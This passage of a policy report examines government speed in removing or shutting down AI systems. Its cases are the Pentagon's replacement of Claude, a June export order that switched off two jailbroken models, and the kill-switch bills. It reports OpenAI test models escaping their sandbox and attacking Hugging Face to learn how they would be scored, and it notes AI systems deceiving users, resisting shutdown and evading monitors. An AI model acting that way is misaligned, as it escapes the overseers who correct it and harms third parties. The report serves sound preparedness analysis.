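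The State Department's chatbot, StateChat, also uses Palantir's software, and thousands of staff use it for summaries, drafting and translation. Its designers had built it on several models, and a person with direct knowledge of the system told FedScoop that the ban had vindicated that choice. Palantir says its software can run many different models, and its commercial customers pick one from a catalogue. On the classified networks, that flexibility was of little use until somebody had approved and installed a second model. The delay therefore seems to have come more from the lack of an approved alternative than from the software's design.

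The speed of replacement also depended on how closely Claude was integrated with other systems. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed that such models are "not just plug and play". Treasury engineers, by contrast, had used Claude as a separate coding assistant and moved to tools from OpenAI and Google. A spokesman said that the change "has proceeded easily". The Treasury secretary had publicly endorsed the ban, so the spokesman had little reason to report trouble, but his claim is plausible because an engineer can change assistants without rebuilding anything else. NASA probably had a harder task. Its inventory listed Claude as the only model for two chatbots, and the agency promised to meet the six-month limit, not to switch at once.

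The evidence favours systems built for several suppliers, but it is limited to one anonymous State Department official's opinion, one Treasury spokesman's statement, and Michael's judgement that relying on a single model had been a mistake. Michael had an interest in blaming the old arrangement, which the previous administration had started. The agencies also differed in much more than their number of suppliers. For example, a slow translation does less harm than a slow answer about an incoming missile.

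Several other facts complicate any attempt to treat 220 days as the normal time for removing a model.

- The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after the order. Few commanders would choose that week to replace a tool that their analysts used every day.
- Users valued Claude. Hegseth himself had praised its "exquisite capabilities", and a former senior official told the BBC that there was concern about moving to OpenAI and other tools. By September, though, Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster.
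- For the first few days the two sides were still trying to make a deal. On 4 March Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that they were "very close".
- The order was under challenge in two courts from 9 March. The California injunction expressly left the department free to change suppliers, so the litigation did not legally block the removal, but officials may have hurried less over an order that a judge might cancel.
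- Rival companies had comparable models on sale and wanted the contracts.

The first four probably lengthened the removal, and the last shortened it. The department might have finished in the spring or summer if there had been no war, but it might not have finished in 2026 if there had been no rivals.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. Section 3252 of the military code covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Both are standing powers, but officials must complete certain steps before using either.

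On 27 August Rita Lin, the federal judge hearing the California case, ruled mostly for Anthropic. She accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers, but found that the government had gone much further in order to punish the company for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment, and that it had given Anthropic no chance to respond. She thought the government's conduct contradicted its stated fears, since Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security, Michael had gone on negotiating, and officials were discussing wider use of Mythos. The government replied that it had lost trust in Anthropic during the negotiations, that refusing a contract term is not protected speech, and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had said nothing in public.

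On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled for the government by two votes to one, under the 2018 Act. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority held that this law does not require hostile intent, and that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term rather than because of its public advocacy. The department had skipped steps the law requires, but the majority considered this harmless. Judge Karen Henderson, who had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, dissented. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), she read the 2018 Act, too, as requiring malice.

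The two courts also gave different weight to similar evidence. According to Steptoe's summary of the appeals ruling, the majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin had considered a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the ordinary commercial version, and noted that Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. The majority also relied on evidence that Anthropic had objected to a military operation. Lin wrote that an executive had asked a contractor about one operation, and recorded as undisputed that Amodei later told the department the company had no objection.

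The case was still open in late November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic, arguing that Hegseth had announced his decision first and found the reasons afterwards. He signed the formal determination four days after his post. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case. The speed of the announcement weakened the government's legal position, because the missing steps helped to defeat one of the two designations and gave Anthropic an argument against the other.

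### Removing a tool that nobody had found compromised

In its reasons, the department came close to describing Claude as a compromised tool. Michael warned in a memo of 2 March, the only analysis behind the designation, that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a deployed model does not change, that Anthropic can't reach it or see what users type, and that an update means installing a whole new model, which the department tests first. The government dropped the claim that Anthropic could manipulate a model already in use.

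The remaining concern was the next model. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court found it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply updates. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, as saying at the hearing that AI "three months from now will be totally different". Lin saw nothing in the record to explain why the department's own tests would miss a hidden change. Those tests give a model prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of other models and people. They should catch a general decline in quality, but would be much weaker at catching behaviour designed to appear only in rare circumstances. On this point Katsas's worry seems reasonable for any supplier, and Lin noted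 the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than other models.

The department kept using Claude to fight a war for months after the order, which suggests that it did not believe Claude was working against it. It could therefore install and test replacements while Claude was still running. If officials had had evidence of a real compromise, they would have had to choose on the first day between switching Claude off just as the bombing began and taking advice from a system they distrusted. They could have switched it off quickly, as agencies did with the SolarWinds software in 2020. The 220 days measure how long it took to replace Claude while it was still available, not how long an emergency shutdown would take.

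Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and its summaries had fed into briefs for senior commanders. If Claude had been compromised, officials would also have had to find those briefs and recheck the decisions based on them, which nobody had to do in 2026. They would probably have had less help with the switch, too. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another company, whereas an intruder, or a model with aims of its own, would have had reasons to make the move harder.

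If the exercise figures are even roughly right, targeting without any such software would have been very slow, since the work took about 100 people in 2003 for every soldier using Maven in 2024. Losing only the language model would have slowed it less, because the map and image recognition would have kept running. By the anonymous official's estimate, targeting would have fallen to about a fifth of its speed until a second model was ready.

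## Emergency action against AI systems in 2026

The American government took seven months to remove Claude from the Defense Department. During that period, in June 2026, it got two newer Anthropic models switched off for every customer in the world within hours of sending a letter. A month later, members of Congress proposed a general power to order such shutdowns, but neither chamber had voted on it by late November.

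### Two models switched off in an evening

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against that use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted organisations for defending their own systems.

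Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which retells a Politico report, says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the administration on Thursday 11 June. Officials had asked Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, for feedback. Senior officials met and spent much of Friday trying to persuade Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw the model voluntarily. He thought they had misunderstood the problem. According to Omni's *Källa*, a Swedish summary of the same report, White House sources say he had a day to comply, while Anthropic employees say they had 90 minutes and saw no concrete evidence.

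| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive warns officials |
| 12 June, about noon | Officials first contact Amodei, by the account of a person close to Anthropic |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's order reaches Anthropic |
| Late on 12 June | Anthropic disables both models for all customers |
| 26 June | The department lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 again |
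| 30 June | The department lifts the remaining controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 |

The decision took about a day from Amazon's warning, and delivering the order took a few hours. The order barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to the models without a licence, including people inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. It did not demand a shutdown, but according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to turn the models off for everyone to be sure of complying. Anthropic said on 30 June that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

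The order took effect this quickly because one company controlled access to both models and complied despite objecting. Customers could also fall back on Anthropic's older models, which the order did not cover. Neither model resisted, so the episode provides little evidence of how long it would take to stop a model that had copied itself elsewhere.

### An old law and a new use

The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for something other exporters may be free to do. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives two legal grounds for the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that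 an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

Both are standing powers, so no vote was needed, but the department had never used them in these ways. It had previously treated a model's "weights" (the numbers that training produces) as something it could control, but never the model itself. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely over the internet is not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, so its sponsors apparently thought the department lacked that power. The rule on military intelligence is tied to particular countries, but the letter covered all foreigners. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its authority.

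This is very close to what officials did in 2008, when, according to Posner and Vermeule, they used old statutes and left the legal arguments for later. The action was also a surprise as policy, because ten days earlier President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most advanced models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. Anthropic then had to apply for a licence under a different law.

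The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reasons, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, so it is hard to judge whether there was an emergency. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the flaws described in Amazon's report, and that every model it tested, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the danger, but anybody with access to those models could repeat the test, which makes the claim more credible. However, Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a report that officials also feared a China-linked group had obtained Mythos. That report had one source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with it.

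If the government was wrong, the order removed a widely used product for 19 days to prevent something that cheaper products could already do. Organisations that were using Mythos 5 to defend their systems also lost access to it for two weeks. If the government was right, the five hours of telephone calls may have been too long a delay.

The controls ended through negotiation. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests from programmers. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warning of serious jailbreaks. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his department had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Hoefer objects that when a government acts company by company, its decisions gradually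 become a rule without the public notice and comment that a regulation would get.

### Hugging Face and the two days after

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company whose platform stores AI models and data for much of the industry. OpenAI was testing how well the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not released, could carry out cyberattacks. It had told them to pursue advanced forms of attack inside a closed test environment, but they got out. Anadolu says they used stolen passwords or keys and a previously unknown software flaw. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 700 copies of the models had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test would be scored.

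OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that the agent was probably its own. OpenAI was running the test, but it took nine days from the start of the attack to recognise this, and Hugging Face noticed the attack first. OpenAI announced its part on 21 July.

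Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill was complete three days before Hugging Face said anything about the attack, since the text that Lieu's office published, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), has a print date of 13 July. The June order is a likelier cause, because the sponsors complain in Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly" use an export law. The attack gave them an occasion to introduce the bill, much as Lehman's failure did for the Treasury's "break the glass" plan.

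On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked the bill by objecting. Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy had told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the November elections.

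The House bill was still with the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, 126 days after its introduction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which somebody would have to introduce it again. That would be less of a setback because Democrats won both chambers in November and Lieu will hold the fourth-ranking post in the House majority. But Trump could still veto it, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) considers the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain for that reason.

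Congress has not treated the Hugging Face attack as an acute crisis. That was probably right in the narrow sense that OpenAI had contained its agents before it announced anything, and the situation was not getting worse. The record does not show how fast Congress would pass a shutdown law if agents were still loose.

### How a shutdown order would work

The House bill would require companies to keep the technical means to stop their models and would let the government order them to use those means. The secretary of homeland security would exercise this power through CISA, the cybersecurity agency that ordered the SolarWinds disconnection in 2020.

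The bill applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must offer the system to outside customers and, with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. CISA would revise both definitions within 90 days of the law and every year after that. The revenue test would need revising because, read literally, it would leave out the new models that people worry about most. A model released in June, for example, earned nothing in the previous year.

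**What triggers an order.** The secretary must determine, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
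- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from whatever is monitoring it;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal nobody intended, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights.

The secretary could order the company to stop the model answering requests, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down, in proportion to the incident. CISA must also consider requiring companies to be able to take milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify this, inspecting the site if necessary.

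**Appeal and penalties.** A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as denied. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other breaches up to $2 million a day. At $20 million a day, a company that only just met the revenue test would owe a year's revenue from the model after 25 days.

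Under the bill, CISA would give orders to some of the richest companies in the world about technology they understand better than it does, whereas under the SolarWinds directive it had to persuade only other federal agencies. The bill would also add to CISA's workload. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, has urged Congress to make sure the agency has enough staff and money for its existing work, according to MeriTalk.

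It is doubtful that the bill covers either the June or the July incident, although its sponsors say it addresses both. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face attack began in a test, partly with an unreleased model. OpenAI would argue that the exception applied. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that an attack on another company's servers had plainly left it. In June, researchers had only found a jailbreak, with no reported harm, so the secretary would probably have had no incident to act on. The bill lets the secretary act after an incident, whereas the June order was meant to prevent one.

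### The arguments over a shutdown power

Paul objected that the Senate bill's mandate was open-ended and could reach search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into a program that checks prescriptions. The House bill's thresholds largely address this concern. The bill covers companies that operate systems that merely incorporate a large model, but a medical software firm would be covered only if it earned $500 million a year from such systems.

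Dependence is a harder problem for the bill's supporters. If hospitals and ministries run on a model, turning it off harms them too. The Dutch government asked Microsoft to delay its DigiNotar update for the same kind of reason. Under the bill, CISA would consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. The option of returning to an earlier version makes sense if the fault first appeared in the latest one, but it doesn't help if the earlier version has the same fault. The bill also doesn't require customers to keep a fallback.

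Misuse is the most serious worry. A federal judge found in August that the administration had used its procurement powers to punish Anthropic for criticising it in public. A secretary with the same motives could declare that a model had concealed an "intention", which is difficult to prove or disprove, and the company would be off the market while it appealed. The bill has no sunset clause, no time limit on orders and no deadline for the report to Congress that it requires after each one. The company's nonpublic submissions would be exempt from freedom of information law, so outsiders would struggle to check the reasons for an order.

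Supporters can reply that the government has already shown it will act without such a law. The June letter gave no reasons and had no published triggers or requirement of proportion, and the bill would supply at least the last two. Anthropic objected to the order but said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process based on technical facts. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors for addressing the question before a crisis forced them to. This is the usual case for a standing power, and Britain's wartime record supports it, since the regulations officials drafted before 1939 worked better than those they improvised in 1914.

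That reply is incomplete, because the bill adds a power without removing any. A secretary of commerce who found its conditions inconvenient could still send another export letter. The bill would address the fear of misuse much better if it made the new procedure the only route for domestic shutdowns and ended each order after 30 days unless the government justified it again.

Kennedy's bill avoids the problem by leaving the switch with the companies. Whether that is enough depends on whose judgement one trusts in a case like June's, when officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and it declined. Leaving the decision to the company protects the public from a panicking government, but it would not have helped that Friday if the government had been right.

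Both bills are also limited because a company can switch off only the copies of a model that it controls. If it has published the model's weights, or the model has escaped with them, other copies will keep running after the company stops its own servers. The House bill lists the way a company releases its weights among the things CISA should consider, but no order to a developer can recall weights that are already out.

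### Britain, California and the European Union

The British government declined an amendment that would have created a comparable power. Ministers could probably still order a British data centre to switch machines off under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, whose emergency powers cover disruption of money, energy, communications and health services. The Act has a 30-day limit, which the American bill lacks. But the Act does not require companies to have a way of stopping a model in place before an emergency, and most of the leading developers are American, so a British order might only cut off British users.

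California got further with the first half of the American bill, the duty to keep an off switch. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to be able to shut them down fully, and to write down in advance when they would do so. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not they were used in risky settings. The House bill has the same $100 million threshold, so it is open to the same objection. California returned to shutdown powers with a proposal in November 2026. It is unclear whether such a state law would survive, because members of Congress are arguing about whether federal AI rules should override state ones. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu would oppose a federal law that stopped states from going further.

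On paper, the European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine the provider if it refuses. The Commission would normally gather evidence first, so this power resembles a product recall more than an emergency stop.

### When nobody tells the government

Governments can use all these powers only after somebody notices a problem and reports it. In June, Amazon told the White House about Fable 5 two days after its release. An intrusion into a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, began on 18 June 2026, and the Australian government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. The Dutch government learned of the DigiNotar intrusion in 2011 11 days faster. Until the Australian government learned of the Medicare intrusion, even a minister with a perfect kill switch and the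 authority to use it would not have known there was a reason to.

The House bill would give companies 15 days from becoming aware of an incident to report it. In the hypothetical bank run, where losses double every five days, they would grow eightfold in that time. California's law on AI developers, SB 53, also allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories for a first report within two days of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure and within five days of a serious security breach. Congress could adopt either the California or the EU deadlines with a short amendment.

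Reporting deadlines shorten only part of the delay, however, because they start when the company knows about the incident. OpenAI would have had no duty to report anything until it realised that the attacker was its own model, and a model that hid its tracks well would delay that discovery indefinitely. The bill makes concealment a ground for a shutdown, but the government can't act on it until the concealment is discovered.

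### Plans for losing control

Researchers use "loss of control" to mean that an AI system is operating outside anybody's control, with no clear way to regain it. Governments have published a good deal about AI incidents in general but much less about loss of control.

The closest thing the United States has to an official plan is CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, from January 2025. It describes what information agencies and companies should voluntarily share when someone attacks an AI system or exploits a flaw in it. CISA developed it through two tabletop exercises in 2024, in which officials and company staff talked through an invented incident. The AI in these exercises was mainly the target. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to add AI to their existing playbooks for responding to cyber incidents, which would help with something like the Hugging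 Face attack. The AI Kill Switch Act would require CISA to publish, within 180 days, voluntary standards for shutting down a model.

Research institutes have gone further than governments. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report from the American research institute RAND by Elika Somani and colleagues, divides the response into detecting the incident, escalating it to people with authority and containing it. These stages match recognition, decision and delivery fairly closely. RAND has also run a game in which players acting as senior American officials faced a wave of damaging cyberattacks without knowing at first who or what was behind them. Their choices depended heavily on whether they believed the attacker was a foreign state, a criminal group or an AI system acting by itself. In July 2026, OpenAI took four days after Hugging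 Face's announcement to establish which of these was responsible, even with full access to its own records.

Anthropic proposes scoring each jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. For the most severe class, it promises to begin countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. A shared scale like this might have shortened the argument in June, when the two sides disagreed mostly about how bad the jailbreak was. But the scale covers only people misusing a model, and assessing a model that acts on its own aims would require a different one.

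In November, House members from both parties set up an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a rapid-response body. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, members will use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened and advise Congress. That could help Congress recognize a crisis sooner, and recognition was the slowest part of the response in 2008. The caucus cannot order anything, and its information would come largely from the companies and agencies involved.

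## Whether the speed would carry over, premise by premise

The hope that governments would cope with an AI disaster because they have acted fast before rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Governments have acted within days in sudden crises.
2. Political agreement and legal authority made them fast, not administrative tools.
3. Officials would recognise a crisis involving compromised AI as quickly as they recognised earlier ones.
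4. Officials could bypass or replace the compromised tools in time.

So the state would act in time.

The argument depends on all four premises. Someone who thought each was 80 percent likely, and independent of the others, should be only 41 percent confident in all four. If a premise failed, the conclusion might still be true, for instance because the harm spread slowly enough for a late response to work, but the argument would no longer give a reason to believe it. The argument also covers only sudden crises, not the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

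### Did governments really act within days?

The best support for this claim is the variety of the cases. Britain passed emergency powers in a day in 1939, Ireland guaranteed its banks overnight in 2008, and Ukraine had martial law in force within hours of the Russian invasion. These countries had different constitutions and faced different threats, so one lucky circumstance can't explain the speed of all three responses.

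But people remember these episodes, and write about them, partly because the governments were quick. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, shows how badly this can mislead. Scholars who wanted to know why some developing countries had grown so fast had mostly studied a few of the best performers: Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five had suppressed or co-opted their trade unions, and many scholars concluded that this helped growth. Geddes scored countries from 1 (free unions) to 4 (unions banned or wholly controlled) and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Within East Asia, the scores accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. Across a much wider set of developing countries they accounted for 7 percent, and the slope was slightly negative. Slow-growing countries had suppressed their unions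 just as often, but they weren't in the sample. (Geddes adds that so simple a test can't disprove the theory.)

A list of laws passed in a day has the same defect, because it leaves out every crisis in which a government delayed. A fairer sample would start with the crises and record what governments did in each.

American hurricanes come fairly close to such a sample, since Congress often has to vote extra money for them. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress enacted the first aid law four days after the president declared a disaster (Congressional Research Service, 2018). After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, the administration took 38 days to ask for money, and the law took three months. Aid for the hurricanes of autumn 2018 took longer still. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2019 Disaster Supplemental Appropriations* records that House members blocked the bill three times during a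 recess in May 2019, when leaders tried to pass it by unanimous consent. The Senate had already passed it by 85 to 8, and the House later passed it by 354 to 58. The president signed it on 6 June, almost eight months after Hurricane Michael hit Florida.

The four-day figure for Katrina is optimistic because it covers only the first instalment of emergency funding. The American broadcaster PBS counts eight emergency funding laws for Katrina between 2005 and 2010.

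The Congressional Research Service's explanation for Sandy helps the optimist, though. When Sandy struck, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had over $7 billion in hand, almost three times as much as before Katrina, because a 2011 budget law had made it easier for Congress to keep the disaster fund full. FEMA could therefore spend in the first weeks without waiting for Congress to pass a new law, so a slow legislature is weak evidence that the government as a whole is slow.

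American gun laws suggest that the same kind of shock can change the law in one state and leave it much as it was in another, depending on which party controls the legislature. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) examines what states did after mass shootings. Its data, which one of the three describes in The Conversation, cover more than 20,000 bills and nearly 3,200 laws in all 50 states between 1990 and 2014. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions doubled in the year after a mass shooting. The study found no significant effect on laws tightening restrictions, or on laws of any kind where Democrats were in control. A mass shooting isn't an acute crisis, since the harm doesn't grow over the following days, so the study is weak evidence about bank runs.

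The premise is true in the sense that governments *can* act within days. But the argument requires that they do so reliably, and there is much less evidence for that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month. That describes ordinary lawmaking, but laws continue at that pace until enough legislators agree that there is an emergency.

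### Agreement, authority and tools

Parliament's record since 1914 shows that it doesn't need computers to be quick. A change in American disaster law shows more directly that authority matters. *Disaster Relief Funding and Emergency Supplemental Appropriations* (Lindsay and Murray, 2011) explains that before 1950 Congress had to act after each disaster before federal aid could flow. The Federal Disaster Relief Act of 1950 let the president decide alone, at a governor's request, which removed a stage of the process without any new equipment. The report doesn't state how many days this saved, but after Hurricane Sandy the saving would have been about three months.

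All of this concerns how quickly governments decide, but the argument uses "fast" in two senses. In the first premise it means that a law or order is in force within days, while the conclusion requires the measure to reach people before the harm is done. The American relief law of March 2020 shows the difference. One signature authorised both the direct payments and the benefits for self-employed people, but the first payments to the self-employed came 23 days after the first direct payments, on average across the states. Both programmes had the same political agreement and legal authority, so the gap must have other causes, and records and software explain much of it. Similarly, Congress voted money for Katrina in four days, but the next year it had to pass another law to correct FEMA's failures in preparing for and responding to the storm.

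Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, tried to work out which government capabilities an AI crisis would call for. They collected scenarios involving loss of control, concentration of power, and the use of AI in biological and cyber attacks, then judged how much different capabilities would help in each one. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came top under nearly every rule they used to rank the capabilities, which fits the optimist's emphasis on political agreement. But under a rule that counted only capabilities that would stop the crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use qualified in 32 percent, the highest share of any. The team had rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, so the exact figures don't mean much.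 It is still plausible that coordination helps in almost every crisis but is rarely enough by itself.

One reason for optimism is that ministers choose measures to suit the machinery they have. In March 2020 they could close the pubs in an evening, and in June 2026 a single letter got two AI models switched off within hours. An order to stop something needs little more than agreement and authority. But payments, medical treatment and anything else that requires a separate decision about each person need more than that, and a state that has just switched off its AI would have to make a great many of those decisions by other means.

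AI tools could also affect whether legislators agree. Legislators agree quickly when they believe the same account of the emergency, as nearly all of them did after Pearl Harbor. If members' offices relied on AI for their briefings, a compromised system could give different members different accounts, and a request for unanimous consent fails if one member objects. Nobody has seen this happen, but it would be an easy way to slow a legislature down.

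### Would officials notice?

Officials notice open sabotage almost at once, as Costa Rica's did in 2022. Some attackers also have to reveal themselves to get what they want, since a ransomware gang that stays hidden can't collect a ransom. An optimist could also fairly argue that worse disasters are harder to miss. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) suggests that extreme incidents, in which regaining control of an AI system would be extremely costly or impossible, may often be easier to detect than smaller ones.

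A tool that quietly misinforms its users doesn't give them that moment of recognition. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) treats a crisis partly as a shared belief that something urgent is wrong, and notes that this belief can form in an instant or take years. The Reagan administration began to treat AIDS as a full-blown health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985, when many Americans had already died. Crisis research, according to the paper, has mostly studied events with a clear beginning and end, such as the Cuban missile crisis. The paper focuses on "creeping" crises, which build up slowly in plain view and may never clearly finish. It counts COVID-19 and the financial crisis among them, although optimists tend to cite both as sudden shocks.

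One pattern they describe would help a hidden compromise persist. The threat appears in scattered incidents, officials deal with each one, and attention fades while the cause remains. A ministry that found its AI system had misreported one region's hospital admissions might correct the figures, log a software fault and go on using the system. DigiNotar did much the same in 2011, when it cancelled the false certificates it had found and believed it had contained the problem. Researchers have also found that AI systems sometimes deceive their users and resist being shut down, so a compromised one might disguise its behaviour as a minor fault.

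Most people planning for AI crises have not started with this problem. Mengesha and colleagues preferred scenarios with a clear trigger or tangible harm because the start of such a crisis is easier to identify. Gruetzemacher calls detection critical but leaves it out, and argues that a response plan should work even when detection is poor. These are reasonable starting points, but both plans begin roughly when somebody has already noticed the crisis.

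The best argument for optimism is that a compromised tool has to fool everyone who could check it. Independent outsiders exposed both the DigiNotar and SolarWinds intrusions. Suppose each outside observer has a 20 percent chance each week of exposing a compromise. With one observer, the average wait is five weeks. With three independent observers, the weekly chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent, and the average wait falls to about two weeks. But if all three get their information from the same AI model, they are in effect one observer, and the average wait is five weeks again.

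Governments could add observers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) recommends that they buy AI tools to strengthen the checks between branches of government, and that they make sure citizens and civil society can detect, document and contest unlawful uses of AI, for example by giving them timely access to AI systems. This would help with recognition as long as auditors and journalists didn't use the same model as the ministry.

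The premise holds where the harm shows up outside the tool's control. A bank run produces queues in the street whatever the finance ministry's software shows. A slow diversion of benefit payments might appear only in the ministry's own accounts, in which case there is no reason to expect anyone to recognise it within days.

### Getting the tool out in time

The events of 2026 support the optimistic view here, at least for the simpler uses of AI. The US Treasury moved its engineers from Claude to rival coding tools within a week. Systems built to work with several suppliers are easier to switch, provided officials have already approved a second model.

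Governments could also make part of the response automatic. Gruetzemacher proposes circuit breakers, which cut a system off when it passes a limit set in advance, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a steep fall. He thinks governments could install them now with little political difficulty, and that a compromised breaker should leave the system disconnected. He recommends them for accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to supervise. He prefers deliberate steps of increasing severity against an AI system that is working to stay in control, because a breaker can't adjust to an opponent that adapts.

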